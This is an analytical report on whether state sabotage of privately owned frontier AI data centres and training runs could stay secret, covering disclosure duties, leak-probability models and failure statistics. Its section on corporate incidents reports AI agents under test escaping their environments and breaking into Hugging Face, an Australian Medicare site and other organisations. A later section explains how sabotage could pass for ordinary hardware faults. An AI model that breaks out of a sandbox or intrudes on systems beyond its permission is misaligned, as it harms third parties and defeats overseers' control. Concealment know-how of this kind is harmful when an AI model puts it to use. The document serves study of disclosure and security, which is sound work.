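# Can an attack on privately owned AI infrastructure stay secret? Corporate disclosure, outside observation and escalation

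## Who owns frontier AI compute and what a secret attack must hide

Frontier AI compute means the large clusters of specialised chips on which companies train and run the most capable AI models. One cluster fills a campus of warehouse-like buildings and can draw as much electricity as a city. Governments now regard these sites as strategic assets, and some strategists expect that a state alarmed by a rival's progress in AI would try to disable the rival's sites by hacking, sabotage or, as a last resort, bombing. Most frontier compute belongs to companies that have shareholders, lenders, customers and insurers, as well as legal duties to report what happens to their business. Nuclear weapons plants, the usual comparison, belong to states, which can close a site and say nothing about an attack. Whether an attack on frontier compute could stay secret therefore depends partly on which companies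 own it.

### Owners, tenants and financiers

In November 2026 the largest site by power available to its computing hardware was a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, was next with about 946 megawatts, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The figures come from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking that the research organisation Epoch AI bases on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that about 80 per cent of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could easily have more power than New Carlisle. Colossus 2 already ranks first by computing capacity, which depends on the chips as well as the power, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database of 86 sites with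 an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute.

None of the three sites serves only its owner. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, owns the chips at Colossus 2 and shares them with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. At Abilene, Crusoe is the builder, Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists Lancium, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure as further partners there.

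Most of the large companies in this list are publicly traded. Amazon and Oracle have been for decades. SpaceX joined them in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November, when its first trades valued it at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The newspaper called Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if one excludes SpaceX and Google's parent Alphabet, which both build such models alongside their other businesses. OpenAI is still private. In September, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that its listing had been delayed. On 4 November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought OpenAI would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026).

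A stock market listing makes facts about a company public before anything has gone wrong. According to the notes in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the number of processors and the megawatts in each phase of the Memphis site came partly from the prospectus that SpaceX filed with US regulators. The other sources were Musk's posts and Epoch AI's own counts of cooling units.

Anthropic rents computing capacity on a very large scale. Its prospectus, as summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), lists about $895 billion of committed purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older 340-megawatt site in Memphis, from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Damage to the site would therefore affect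 both SpaceX's property and Anthropic's work, and two listed companies with separate lawyers and reporting duties would have to decide what to tell investors.

Amazon and Google, which rent computing capacity to Anthropic, each held a stake in the company worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Several chip makers, including Nvidia and TSMC, bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Public investors have little control, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes and a trust elects four of the seven directors. The company must still keep public investors informed. Foreign governments also fund part of the wider industry. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that Gulf states, especially the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have used sovereign wealth to invest in AI infrastructure.

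Very few people work at these sites once builders have left. TeraWulf told a local planning board in 2024 to expect 35 to 40 permanent jobs for up to 500 megawatts at Lake Mariner, its campus on the shore of Lake Ontario in New York State. Many others have an interest in the site, however. According to TecnoAndroid's *Data center Lake Mariner, incendio e idranti a secco*, TeraWulf owns the campus but leases the land from a company belonging to its own chief executive. The British firm Fluidstack is to operate it. Google guarantees Fluidstack's lease payments and holds warrants (rights to buy shares) for a 14 per cent stake, and Anthropic is among the companies whose demand for computing the site serves. Computer Weekly's *Datacentre dive* describes a reporter's tour of Lake Mariner as the guest of Schneider Electric, which had delivered $290 million of equipment to it. He could take notes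 but no photographs.

### Four facts, and three kinds of attack

Four things about an attack on a site like these may stay hidden: that something happened, that it was deliberate, who did it, and how much damage it did. These often don't become public together, as even an ordinary fire shows.

At about 8:30 on the morning of 7 May 2026, a fire broke out at the back of a NorthC data centre in Almere, in the Netherlands. The regional safety authority sent an alert telling people nearby to close their windows and turn off ventilation. Local reporters covered the fire within hours, and Techzine's *Fire at Dutch NorthC data center, all personnel evacuated in time* had appeared in the trade press by 12:09. At 15:00 the building was still burning and nobody could enter, and NorthC said it could not be certain about the cause or the exact extent of the damage.

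So the public would have learned of the fire whether or not NorthC disclosed it. That afternoon, NorthC knew no more than the neighbours about whether the fire was deliberate. Nobody in these reports suspected arson, but arson would have produced much the same news. The Almere building was an ordinary commercial data centre, far smaller than New Carlisle, where a fire would probably draw more reporters and a longer investigation.

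ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* gives only a rough indication of how often the cause of such an event stays out of public view. The Russian report relays figures from a public register of data-centre incidents. In 53 of 93 incidents, published accounts did not identify the equipment at fault, though owners and insurers may well know what it was in many of these cases. The register draws on published material, so it excludes incidents that were never reported publicly.

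The four facts help distinguish three kinds of attack. In a clandestine attack, the operation goes unnoticed. In a covert attack, people may notice the effects, but the state behind it hides or denies its role. In an acknowledged attack, the state admits or claims responsibility.

A clandestine attack stays secret until somebody establishes that it was deliberate. If a data hall burns down and everybody blames a battery, the fire is public but the operation is still secret. An attack stays covert even if everyone agrees it was sabotage, as long as the sponsor can plausibly deny responsibility. The danger to the sponsor is attribution, the finding of who carried out an attack. Attribution can be public or private. A government that identifies the culprit may have its own reasons to keep quiet, in which case the attack remains covert to everybody else.

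On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Gulf facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Brookings reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and that Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain facility because it helped support US military operations. Iran later declared eighteen technology companies legitimate military targets, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Because Iran openly claimed the attack and Amazon confirmed it, little could be kept secret except the extent of the damage.

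### The proposal that states sabotage each other's AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case for threatening such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing to build an AI far beyond everyone else's threatens other states, which would be in danger if it lost control of the system and at its mercy if it kept control. Rivals will therefore disable the project, and a government that expects this has reason not to start the race. The three think the AI superpowers are already in this position, and they want states to make it explicit and stable.

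Hendrycks and colleagues set out the measures in order of severity. The first is espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where it is weak. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a model's training so that the finished product is "lackluster". If subtlety proves too constraining, the attacker can stop the work with an overt cyberattack, for instance on the systems that cool or power a site. The next step is physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary, followed in the worst case by wider hostilities.

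Quieter measures look more realistic against the largest American sites. Vogt and Kollars observe that data centres inside large countries such as the United States and China have some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. A missile strike on a data centre in Indiana would start a war, while sabotage that made a training run disappointing might not even prompt an inquiry.

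That is why covert sabotage matters so much to the proposal, and such sabotage can't work as described unless some of the four facts stay hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some cyberattacks to leave few signs of intrusion and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout", because training runs are unpredictable even without interference and a bad result has plenty of innocent explanations. The owner may notice that something went wrong and never learn that it was deliberate. By the definitions above, this would be a clandestine attack, whatever it is called. Their model is Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The example is slightly awkward, because a small private security company in Belarus found the program in 2010 after it had spread beyond the plant.

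Another part of the proposal conflicts with keeping sabotage covert. Deterrence requires that each side's readiness to sabotage be common knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues want the steps on the escalation ladder to be clear so that nobody misreads an attack and overreacts. The threat could be public and the act hidden, but a government that believes its new model failed on its own learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again. The attacker might do better if the rival government knew what had happened and the public did not. Both governments would then have to keep quiet, and so would whoever owns the computers. Yet the ladder describes moves between states, even though Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of the world's most powerful corporations are paying for the projects.

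### Silence at al-Kibar

Two hostile governments once managed something close to this. Early on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. It held a nearly complete nuclear reactor suited to making plutonium for weapons. According to US intelligence, North Korea had helped build the reactor.

Syria announced the same day that its air defences had fired on intruding Israeli aircraft and that the aircraft had dropped munitions on empty land. President Bashar al-Assad later said the target was an unused military building. Within weeks Syria had cleared the ruins, and it then built a new structure on the site. Israel neither confirmed nor denied the raid, and its military censor stopped the country's newspapers from reporting what their journalists knew. The United States, which had discussed the reactor with Israel beforehand, did not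 publicly identify the target until April 2008, when officials briefed Congress and the press and released photographs. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Israel acknowledged the strike in March 2018, more than ten years after the raid.

Syria itself reported an Israeli incursion, so the first three facts were partly public on the first day. Foreign journalists had much of the rest by the middle of October, and that month the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published commercial satellite images of the building and then of the bare ground where it had stood. Syria concealed the damage because admitting what it had lost would have revealed a reactor it had never declared to the atomic agency. Israel did not acknowledge the attack because its officials feared that boasting openly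 would force Assad to retaliate.

Several parties could have said more, but each had a reason not to. Israel wanted to avoid a war, and Syria wanted to avoid inspectors. The United States also worried about Syrian retaliation and was in nuclear talks with North Korea, which condemned the raid and denied any nuclear dealings with Syria. The people who had worked on the reactor answered to the Syrian state, and the reactor had no shareholders, no lender with a claim on the building and no customers who lost service. Syria did not retaliate, though the silence may not be the reason, since Syria was much the weaker side and might have held back anyway. The episode still fits the political scientist Austin Carson's theory that adversaries sometimes help keep each other's secrets to limit a war.

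Amazon would struggle to hide an attack on its New Carlisle campus the way Syria hid what Israel bombed in its desert in 2007. Epoch AI puts the campus's capital cost at $39.3 billion and tracks new buildings there using satellite images. If a strike destroyed a data hall, Anthropic would want the lost computing capacity replaced, and investors in both companies would want an explanation. A sabotaged training run would be easier to hide, because the buildings would be intact and Anthropic itself might mistake the damage for an error by its own engineers. A company that did suspect sabotage might also prefer to keep it from customers and competitors for as long as the law allowed.

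Can an attack on a privately owned AI site stay secret? If so, which of the four facts can the attacker hide, from whom and for how long? If the owner's duties or outsiders' curiosity make an attack public whether or not either government wants it (forced disclosure), what happens to escalation, the rise of a conflict in intensity or scope?

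## The case that an attack on a company will become public

Three governments held most of the evidence about al-Kibar, and all three kept quiet. An attack on a company leaves evidence with many more people. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) argues that private actors can now choose to reveal secrets whose release states once controlled. The paper focuses on commercial satellites, and its survey experiments tested how their images affect public opinion. In 2021 researchers at the Federation of American Scientists used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos in western China. US Strategic Command had probably known about the silos for some time, but it came close to confirming them only after the researchers published their findings. Writing for Good Authority, a political science website, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos noted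 that private organisations, not leaders in Beijing or Washington, had decided when the news came out.

Those researchers had only satellite images, but the owner of a damaged data centre would have the wreckage, the computer logs and the repair bill. If an explosion disabled several data halls at New Carlisle, the electricity company would see a large drop in demand. Firefighters would come, and then local reporters, as they did in Almere. Anthropic would have to tell its customers why service had slowed, and suppliers who also deal with its rivals would hear that it was looking for replacement capacity. Lenders and insurers would ask what was left of the hardware. Brookings calls data centres "costly to conceal", and damage on that scale would be at least as hard to hide.

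No government could order all of these people to be silent. US officials could ask Amazon for discretion and hold anyone with a security clearance to its terms. They would have less influence over a Taiwanese supplier, a Gulf investor or a European customer. They would have very little over the American press, because in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Israel's military censor, by contrast, could block stories in Israeli newspapers in 2007. The attacking government would be in an even weaker position than US officials, because it would depend on the discretion of people it had just harmed.

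More people also learn of an attack as the company responds to it. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By the end of the month OpenAI (2026) had announced that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check its account of the incident and that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research were assessing how the agents had behaved.

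### The odds that everybody stays quiet

If n parties know about an attack and each independently discloses it with probability p, the attack stays secret with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If each party is 80 per cent likely to stay silent, the chance that all of them do is about 11 per cent for ten parties and about 1 per cent for twenty.

Parties differ in how likely they are to disclose an attack, and for the same average chance of disclosure, these differences make secrecy less likely. The general formula multiplies together each party's chance of staying silent, so one party that is certain to speak brings the product to zero. If two of the ten parties would certainly speak and the other eight never would, the average chance of disclosure is still 20 per cent, but the attack is certain to become public. The argument that an attack will become public therefore requires only one party that nobody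 can silence.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the parties act independently, because they may share a reason to stay silent. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, so bad news about Anthropic costs both companies money. Confidentiality clauses bind suppliers and lenders alike, and a government could ask every domestic firm to stay quiet at once. Most importantly, no party can disclose an attack that none of them has noticed. Let c be the chance that some shared cause keeps every party quiet. The secret then survives with probability c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ, which cannot fall below c however many parties there are. If c is 0.3, the secret has a 38 per cent chance of surviving with ten parties and a 30 per cent chance with a hundred.

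So the argument depends mostly on c, which varies with the attack. It is close to zero after an explosion but could be large if somebody has quietly spoiled a training run.

Dependence between the parties can also make disclosure more likely, because a party that expects another to publish has a reason to go first. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts showing that officials in Canberra feared OpenAI would be first to publish news of its agent's intrusion into a government website.

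One disclosure can also prompt others. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, which had run those tests with Anthropic, told Google in late July that Gemini had also broken into three companies, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. OpenAI's own review found the Australian case, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports.

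Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Irregular was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. All four laboratories had the same testing contractor, so it counts as one party here.

### What employees know and whom they can tell

An attack is hard to hide from employees, because they find and repair the damage. It is less clear how many would know. A site may have only a few dozen permanent staff, as TeraWulf forecast for Lake Mariner, but the tenant's engineers, the security teams, the lawyers and the executives would soon be involved.

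The best-known attempt to turn such numbers into a forecast is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, by the physicist Grimes (2016). He assumes that one leak from any insider, deliberate or accidental, exposes a secret, and that leaks are rare and independent of each other. If N people know the secret and each has a chance r of leaking it in a year, the probability of exposure after t years is L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]). He estimated r from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For each, he took a generous figure for the number of people involved, assumed at least an even chance of exposure by the time the story broke, and solved for r. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gave the lowest value, 4.09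 in a million. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gave 2.45 in 10,000, about sixty times as much.

By this formula, the number of people who know about an attack is not enough on its own to make a leak likely. If 1,000 employees knew, the chance that one of them would expose it within a year would be about 0.4 per cent at the PRISM rate and about 20 per cent at the FBI rate. For 100 employees, the figures are 0.04 and 2.4 per cent. Grimes calculates that about 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure.

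The formula is less reliable than its precision implies. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes had used the wrong equation for groups that shrink over time. Grimes accepted this in *Correction* (2016), though his results for groups of constant size stand. Martin Robbins, commenting in the same thread, rightly objected that nobody can derive a general leak rate from three cases when the rate in one is more than fifty times the rate in the others. Grimes meant the PRISM rate only as a lower bound, and he counted the agency's entire staff to get it.

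Employees of an attacked company also differ from the people Grimes studied. He assumed that most insiders were committed to concealment, and in his cases the institution they worked for had misconduct to hide. A company that a foreign state has attacked is the victim. Most of its employees will have done nothing they need to hide, and some will be angry with the attacker or with managers who ignored warnings. Leaking is also less risky for an AI engineer, who may lose a job but can often find another, than for an intelligence contractor, who may go to prison.

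Many employees of AI companies, however, have a financial reason to keep an attack secret, because they own shares in their company that would lose value on bad news. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that put their vested equity at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to enforce such agreements or punish staff who went public about risks after internal channels had failed.

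American law protects whistleblowers more for reporting to the authorities than for talking to the press. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in large cases, but it keeps their tips confidential. A California law in force since January 2026 protects AI company staff who assess safety risks if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to a manager who can act on it. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a Seattle newspaper, because the law protecting whistleblowers at listed companies doesn't cover leaks to the press. A cautious employee is therefore more likely to tell the government than the press, and the government may also prefer to keep the attack secret.

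An earlier incident at OpenAI shows that a breach known to a whole company can stay out of the news for more than a year and still leak. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where staff discussed their work and took details about the design of OpenAI's technology. According to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public. They also did not tell the FBI, because they didn't think the hacker had ties to a foreign government, Fortune (2024) reported. The New York Times published the story in July 2024 after two people familiar with the incident described it to the paper, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*.

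If about 500 people knew about the breach, Grimes's leak rate for PRISM implies a 1 in 400 chance that it would come out within fifteen months. Applying his method to the breach gives a rate of about 1.6 in 1,000 per person per year, roughly 400 times the PRISM rate, but one case chosen because it leaked can't establish a rate.

The timing matters more than the number. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, responded to the breach with a memo to the board that criticised the company's defences against foreign spies. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 and has said the memo was not the reason. He alluded to a breach on a podcast shortly before the newspaper published its account. Leaks seem to come in bursts, when people fall out with their employer, which a formula with a steady annual rate can't capture.

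Some leaks are accidental. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that in late March 2026 a badly configured publishing system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public. Five days later a routine update exposed the source code of the company's programming tool.

### How long AI companies kept incidents quiet

The table below lists six incidents that a company might have preferred not to discuss. None was an attack by a state. Many of the dates come from the accounts above. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives the start of the Hugging Face intrusion, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the warning signs that preceded it, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives most of the Australian dates.

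| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Public learned | Known but unpublished | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker reads OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | About 15 months | Two insiders, through The New York Times |
| OpenAI staff see agents breaking test rules | Late May and June 2026 | Late May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | About 3 months | OpenAI, in a report it had promised under pressure |
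| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face within days, OpenAI by 21 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (the culprit) | Days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 6 days | Anthropic, after OpenAI's admission |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May 2026 | Late July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | About 7 weeks | The Wall Street Journal |
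| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare website | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | 23 September 2026 | At least 3 weeks | Australia's prime minister |

In each of the four break-ins of 2026, the public found out within about eight weeks after someone outside the responsible company did. By contrast, OpenAI discussed the breach of its staff forum only internally, and it stayed out of the news for fifteen months. Four cases prove little, but they match what the many-parties argument predicts.

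Outsiders did more than voluntary company policies to make these incidents public. Google decided not to publish because its model had done no damage, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security flaws and report them privately. By the time it confirmed the break-ins, it had told the three companies and the federal authorities, but the public learned of them only because the Journal asked. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports. The Australian incident was not among them, although OpenAI had known of it since August. The framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", so the incidents with the most outside victims can be the last to appear in full. A week after the framework came out, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion and complained that OpenAI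 had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The extent of the damage at Hugging Face became public more slowly than the attack itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentioned unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Over the following week, AI executives demanded more detail from OpenAI, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report, which appeared on 26 August. It revealed that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It also revealed that OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and that the staff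 on duty had let the test continue. By then, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena.

The Hugging Face case is much weaker evidence that the public would learn who was responsible. Hugging Face published its notice without knowing who had attacked it, and OpenAI identified itself five days later. Anthropic and Google also confirmed what their own models had done. These companies had records of their models' actions, had no hostile intent, and had to answer to customers and regulators. A state that had sabotaged a rival's data centre would be unlikely to confess, so the victim might disclose the attack within a week without knowing who carried it out.

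The table can't show what share of incidents come out, because it omits those that are still secret. Its delays are also likely to be too short on average, since any secret from 2026 that will take three years to emerge is missing. Grimes acknowledged that the same problem, in his sample of exposed conspiracies, might have inflated his leak rates. The cases give a rough idea of how much might be missing, since only one of the four victims, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion itself. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, even though one of the break-ins dated back to April. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare website, apparently learned of its intrusion from an email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day.

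Those who expect disclosure can reply that these were small intrusions. In the most serious of the Claude cases, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, and the Australian files held aggregate health statistics. Nobody had to explain a loss of service. An attack meant to set back a frontier AI project would have to destroy or delay something far more valuable, and the owner, the tenant and their investors would all look for the cause. This argument is good if the attack burns a data hall, but weak if it spoils a training run.

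## The case that sabotage can stay hidden

If quiet sabotage makes a company's new model slightly worse than expected, the company will probably blame its data or design choices and start planning the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues place such attacks below overt sabotage on their proposed escalation ladder, together with cyberattacks that make chips fail more often.

Sabotage could stay hidden even if lenders, suppliers and employees talk, as long as none of them knows it happened. If the owner sees only a disappointing model, it has no attack to report to regulators, and a disgruntled engineer has nothing about one to leak. In the secrecy formula, c could then be close to one.

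An intruder may also go unnoticed for a long time. Chinese state hackers have got into critical American networks and stayed there for months or even years before anyone noticed, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. The report concludes that AI data centres are not on course to withstand advanced state attackers.

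### Ordinary failures as cover

Training a frontier model spreads a single calculation across tens of thousands of chips. The chips exchange results after every step, and in the usual set-up the whole run stops if one fails. Software, or less often an engineer, then replaces the faulty machine and restarts the run from the last saved copy of the model.

Large AI training runs are often interrupted. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or nearly eight a day, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

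Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) classifies 678 unexpected interruptions in a training job on about 32,000 chips. The job averaged 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total if each server held eight chips. The researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

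Failures happen this often even when each part is reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that lets such chips communicate, gives the example of network links that last five years on average. That is about 44,000 hours, so in a cluster with 100,000 links, one fails roughly every 26 minutes.

The owner notices an interruption, but a chip can also return a wrong number without reporting any error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) injected such errors into small models. Some can pass for harmless numerical noise, while others make the training error jump or stop the model from improving.

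The source of a wrong number is also hard to find. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that one corrupted result can contaminate the update that every machine then applies. It reports that more than 10 per cent of the incidents on ByteDance's training platform were hard to detect or trace. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the faulty chips.

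The owner usually has little reason to investigate that thoroughly, because thousands of expensive chips stand idle during an investigation. Wan and colleagues designed ByteDance's system to remove every suspect machine quickly, even if some are healthy, and leave the exact cause for later. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled everything else.

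Meta's records of its later job don't rule out sabotage, even though engineers put only 7 of the 678 interruptions in the category "unknown". A category such as memory failure records which part failed but seldom why, so the table would look the same if somebody had tampered with a few of the machines.

Developers also keep changing the code during training. One ByteDance job on 1,000 chips went through 28 runs in ten days because of faults and engineers' adjustments. If performance drops after a restart, the cause may be the new code, a new machine or the data, and the owner has no clean run to compare with the disappointing one. It does have a forecast of how well the model will learn, extrapolated from smaller models. A big shortfall would prompt questions, but a small one could fall within the forecast's margin of error.

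### How much a failure says about sabotage

Under Bayes' rule, the odds of sabotage after new evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if somebody is sabotaging the run divided by its probability if nobody is.

Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of sabotage, or odds of 1 to 99. A run without sabotage has nine failures a day, as in Meta's job on 32,000 chips, and a saboteur would add one more a day. The next failure then has a likelihood ratio of 10/9, which raises the probability of sabotage from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, too low for a sensible manager to act on.

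Evidence from repeated failures accumulates slowly. If N failures occur in T days, the likelihood ratio is (10/9)ᴺ × e⁻ᵀ. The second factor lowers the odds of sabotage as time passes, because a sabotaged run should produce more failures than an honest one. After 30 days with 300 failures, where an honest run would average 270, the ratio is about 5 and the probability of sabotage is 4.8 per cent. After 90 days with 900 failures, the ratio is about 125 and the probability is 56 per cent.

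This assumes that the owner knows exactly how often a run without sabotage fails, which is unrealistic. Suppose that one in ten such runs has ten failures a day for an innocent reason, such as a bad batch of chips. The likelihood ratio can then never rise much above 10, and the probability of sabotage levels off at about 9 per cent, no matter how long the record is.

The owner learns more if the same fault comes back after engineers have replaced the machine. Suppose a hardware fault reappears on fresh machines 5 per cent of the time, while a software fault reappears 80 per cent of the time, whether a careless programmer or a saboteur put it there. Before any recurrence, the owner puts the probability of a hardware cause at 92 per cent, an honest software bug at 7 per cent (about the share of bugs in Meta's job) and sabotage at 1 per cent. After the fault has come back twice, the figures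 are about 4 per cent for hardware, 84 for a bug and 12 for sabotage. Further recurrences can't raise the probability of sabotage above 12.5 per cent, because an honest bug is just as likely to cause them.

All of these inputs are invented except the two rates from Meta's job, and a different starting suspicion would change the results, but the pattern doesn't depend on the inputs. The owner can count failures to learn where to look, but can only tell sabotage from a mistake by examining the code and the machines. Whether sabotage stays hidden depends on how willing the owner is to examine them when an honest bug is the more likely explanation.

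### Stuxnet, fast16 and a Ukrainian grain company

States have already exploited engineers' habit of blaming themselves. Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the United States tested Stuxnet, the example Hendrycks and colleagues use, early in 2006, and that a Dutch mole installed it in Iran in the autumn of 2007. Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges a little at a time and showed the operators normal readings, so that they couldn't pinpoint the problem. The aim was to buy time for negotiations.

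Iran's engineers could see that centrifuges were breaking, but for about three years they did not know that the cause was sabotage. The Stuxnet malware was discovered in 2010 because it crashed computers outside the plant. In June 2012 The New York Times reported, citing officials, that the United States and Israel had built it. Neither government has formally admitted this.

Another program, fast16, is a closer parallel to a spoiled training run because it falsified the results of calculations without damaging the machines. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), published that April, was the first public analysis of the program. It found that the core parts dated from 2005 and that the program introduced small, systematic errors into high-precision engineering software. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the tampering began only when the software was simulating the detonation of a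 nuclear weapon.

David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, believes that the target was Iran. Engineers there would have seen a sound design fail on the screen, he told Zero Day, and would have wasted time and money on a problem that didn't exist. Symantec found signs that the attackers had added support for an older version of the software after covering a newer one, possibly because the engineers distrusted the new version and went back to the old one. If so, the engineers noticed the effect but blamed the wrong cause, as the owner of a spoiled training run might.

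In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and the name fast16 appeared in one of them. That October somebody uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a public archive of suspicious files. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a SentinelOne researcher, found it in 2019 but took several years to work out what it did. Nobody has firmly established who wrote it, although the evidence points to the United States, Israel or an ally. Nobody has confirmed a victim or measured the harm.

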